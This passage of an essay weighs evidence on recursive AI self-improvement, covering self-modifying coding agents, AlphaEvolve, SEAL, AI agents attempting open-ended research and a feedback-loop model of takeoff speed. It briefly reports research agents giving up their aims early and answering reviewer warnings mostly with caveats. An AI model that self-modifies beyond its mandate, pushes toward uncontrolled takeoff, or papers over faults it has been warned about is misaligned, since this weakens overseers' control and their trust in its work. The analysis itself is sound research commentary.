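Zhang and colleagues ran two comparisons to test whether the agents were building on their own gains. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon tapered off. When the search kept only the latest version, one bad change made later improvements harder. The line leading to the best SWE-bench agent twice passed through a version that scored worse than its parent, and the archive let the search continue from there. These results are good evidence that better agents made better changes, at least for one kind of task over 80 rounds.

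A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and produced an agent about as good as the best human-written open-source agent, but worse than the best commercial ones. The fixed model limits how much the agents can improve, and they can't change the rules for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would keep producing gains.

Later systems relax some of these limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which takes into account how productive all of an agent's descendants are. Christiano points out that natural selection can't favour a trait for its future benefits. A search that keeps an archive,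 however, can go back to an agent whose descendants turned out well.

### Programs that speed up the next model

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the language model stays the same. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system whose gains reached the training of Gemini, the language model it uses. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. Gemini proposes changes to some of the better ones, an automatic test scores the results, and the scores determine which programs Gemini works on next.

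One of these programs found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. By Google DeepMind's own figures, this made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and it simplified a circuit in a forthcoming AI chip. According to a later update, AlphaEvolve has since worked on circuits for the next generation of these chips.

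A large improvement to one part of training can have little effect on the whole run. AlphaEvolve made one operation 23% faster but shortened training by only 1%, so that operation must have taken up only about 5% of the training time. Even making it infinitely fast would have shortened training by only about 5%. By a common estimate, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a 1% saving equals about three days of ordinary progress.

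AlphaEvolve's results in mathematics are more impressive. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. Google DeepMind also tried it on more than 50 open problems, where it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

But people do an important part of the work. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares AlphaEvolve's loop to natural selection and says the user typically provides the test that serves as fitness. The user also states the problem and supplies a first program. In the projects that *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes, experts spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

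### A model that writes its own lessons

Neither system addresses what a model forgets between sessions. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tried to turn what a model has just read into a lasting change in its weights. They compare this to a student rewriting lecture notes before an exam.

Their system, SEAL, has two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage, writes a list of its implications, and then trains on that list. In the outer loop, the researchers test the updated model on questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. They then train the model to write more lists like the ones that helped most.

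The table shows the share of questions that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered correctly. In the last column, it trained on 200 passages together.

| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
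| The passage and its own notes, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the bare passage hardly helped, which fits Ruthenis's complaint that a model doesn't gain usable facts just by training on a text. Notes helped a good deal. Learning to write better notes added 7.3 percentage points with one passage, but only 2.8 with 200. With one passage, the model's notes overtook GPT-4.1's after just two rounds of the outer loop, and further rounds helped less and less.

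In a second experiment, a smaller model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles. It succeeded in 72.5% of its attempts, compared with 20% before the outer loop. But Zweiger and colleagues used only eight test puzzles, and they picked ones they knew the model could solve with the right training.

As SEAL's model learned a series of passages, its scores on the earlier ones gradually fell. This forgetting is a serious obstacle to building up knowledge over many rounds, as are the losses between generations of animals. Testing is also slow. Each set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds because the researchers have to train and test a changed model each time. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), notes that a model could in principle modify itself with any code, but that both projects allow only changes to training data and settings.

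### Research without an answer key

All three systems need someone to supply a way of judging the results, such as a coding test, a measurement of speed or a set of questions with known answers. Pope set the same condition for training on self-made data. Much of AI research has no such way of judging results, because researchers have to decide which questions are worth asking and when an approach has failed.

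Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and further computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

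The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6 and the graders rejected both. The agents proposed research directions close to those of the human authors, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. AI reviewers warned them about many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They left more than half of their credit unspent.

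This pattern fits Byrnes's account of autonomous learning. The agents could generate ideas, but they were poor at selecting good ones and building on them. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach. But Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same faults when they repeated one of the tests with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software. AI companies have released stronger models since, so the result may understate what agents can do now.

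### What the companies report

Public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several of the figures below. The 26% figure comes from a September 2026 Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development. Outsiders have not verified any of these figures.

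| Measure | Reported change | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added per engineer per day | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Research decisions on which Claude did better than people | From 50% for models released in 2025 to 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | From under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August | Anthropic |
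| Staff's own estimate of how much Claude raises their productivity | About fourfold, in spring 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of research computing spent on running coding models | Up 100-fold in six months, to July 2026 | OpenAI |

These figures are much better evidence of how widely the companies use AI than of how fast research is moving. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads, and Claude does that work under human supervision. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI has made its research significantly faster, but that it doesn't believe the research is moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

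Large gains on some tasks can produce only a modest gain overall. Suppose writing code was half the work and became eight times faster, while the rest took as long as before. The whole would take 0.5 + 0.5/8 of the original time, or about 56%, so research would be only 1.8 times as fast. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic already has this problem, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

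People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. A 2025 experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, notes that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys about how much AI helps. METR also criticizes the report for leaving out the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI can do all of it.

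### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how strongly each gain feeds the next. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up even without more researchers or computers. This is close to Yudkowsky's question of whether *k* is above one. In their model, it happens if

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

where the three numbers measure the links in a loop:

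- *r* is how much algorithms improve in the long run when research effort increases. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while research effort has also grown about threefold, so they set *r* to 1.
- *e* is how much research effort gains from a more capable model. They have almost no direct evidence for it.
- *c* is how much a more efficient algorithm raises a model's capability. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and estimate *c* at 6.5. A tenfold gain in efficiency then adds about 15 points.

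With these values, the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no proven benefit. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff estimate, the gain is about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have required productivity to rise roughly tenfold.

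The table shows what smaller gains would imply. The 1.4-fold and twofold gains mark the ends of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey. The last column compares the long-run pace of algorithmic progress, at a fixed amount of training compute, with the pace if AI contributed nothing.

| Rise in research productivity over 16 points | Rise per point | Strength of the loop | Pace of algorithmic progress |
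|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 | 1.2 times |
| Twofold | 4% | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| Fourfold | 9% | 0.56 | 2.3 times |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough but seems to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and that even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the gain to research, because research also needs computing power for experiments.

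Their conclusion is sensitive to *r*, however. They also mention a 2026 estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, counting every stage of development. If research effort still grew only threefold, *r* would be about 2.1. The loop's strength would then be 1.2, above the threshold, if productivity rose fourfold, and 0.6 if it rose twofold. The calculation shows which quantities matter, but it can't establish that the loop is below the threshold.

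The model also casts doubt on I. J. Good's certainty that an intelligence explosion would follow. Even if AI did all the research, progress could slow down if each new idea was much harder to find than the last. A loop can also start strong and then weaken. If AI improves only one of two processes that training needs, then once that process takes almost no time, further gains in it don't help until the other improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", and think AI may first speed up in areas where a computer can check the results, such as software and mathematics.

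### The record since 2023

If AI systems were already improving their successors in a runaway loop, the best models' scores should be rising faster and faster. Epoch AI's index is the best single record of those scores, although its figures differ slightly between editions.

| Model | Release | Index | Points a year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
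| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The apparent steady acceleration in the last column may be misleading because it depends on which four models we compare. Epoch AI instead fits a trend to all the record-setting models, and reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. A later Epoch page, with data up to the start of September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The pace therefore nearly doubled once and has since stayed roughly constant, at 14 to 16 points a year depending on the period.

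Growth in computation and better algorithms can explain that pace without a runaway loop. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year. Together with a threefold gain from algorithms, this is equivalent to 12 to 15 times as much computation each year. By their estimate of *c*, that should add 16 to 18 points. Some of the gain from algorithms may come from AI, but the index shows no sign of a large extra contribution.

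Christiano's view fits this record best, since he expected the best systems in the field to improve without sudden leaps. But he also expected growth to speed up as AI became more useful, and that hasn't yet happened in two years of progress at a nearly constant pace. Pope also expected that training would not produce a jump like the one humans made, but his argument for a fast takeoff through AI research remains untested.

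The record is mild evidence against the sharp turn Soares predicts, because AI ability has spread across many fields without one. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they expect the turn only after some unknown threshold. Byrnes expects language models to level off, but by this index they have not. His main forecast concerns a different kind of algorithm, so the index hardly tests it.

A steady index does count against one kind of sudden takeoff. If the loop strengthened slowly towards its threshold, progress should speed up well before the loop reached it. At a strength of 0.8, for example, algorithms would eventually improve five times as fast as they would without AI. But this effect takes time to appear. By Anthropic's figures, Claude led almost none of the company's research in February 2026, and a model that benefits from this year's changes may not come out until next year.

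The index is much less informative about a jump that comes from a new algorithm or from gaining a missing ability. An algorithm has no effect on the scores until someone finds it. Tests can also run out of hard enough tasks. METR estimated a task length of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and, according to Anthropic, said this was near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. The research judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found lacking is even harder to score, so a sudden improvement in it might show up only in the models it helped to build.
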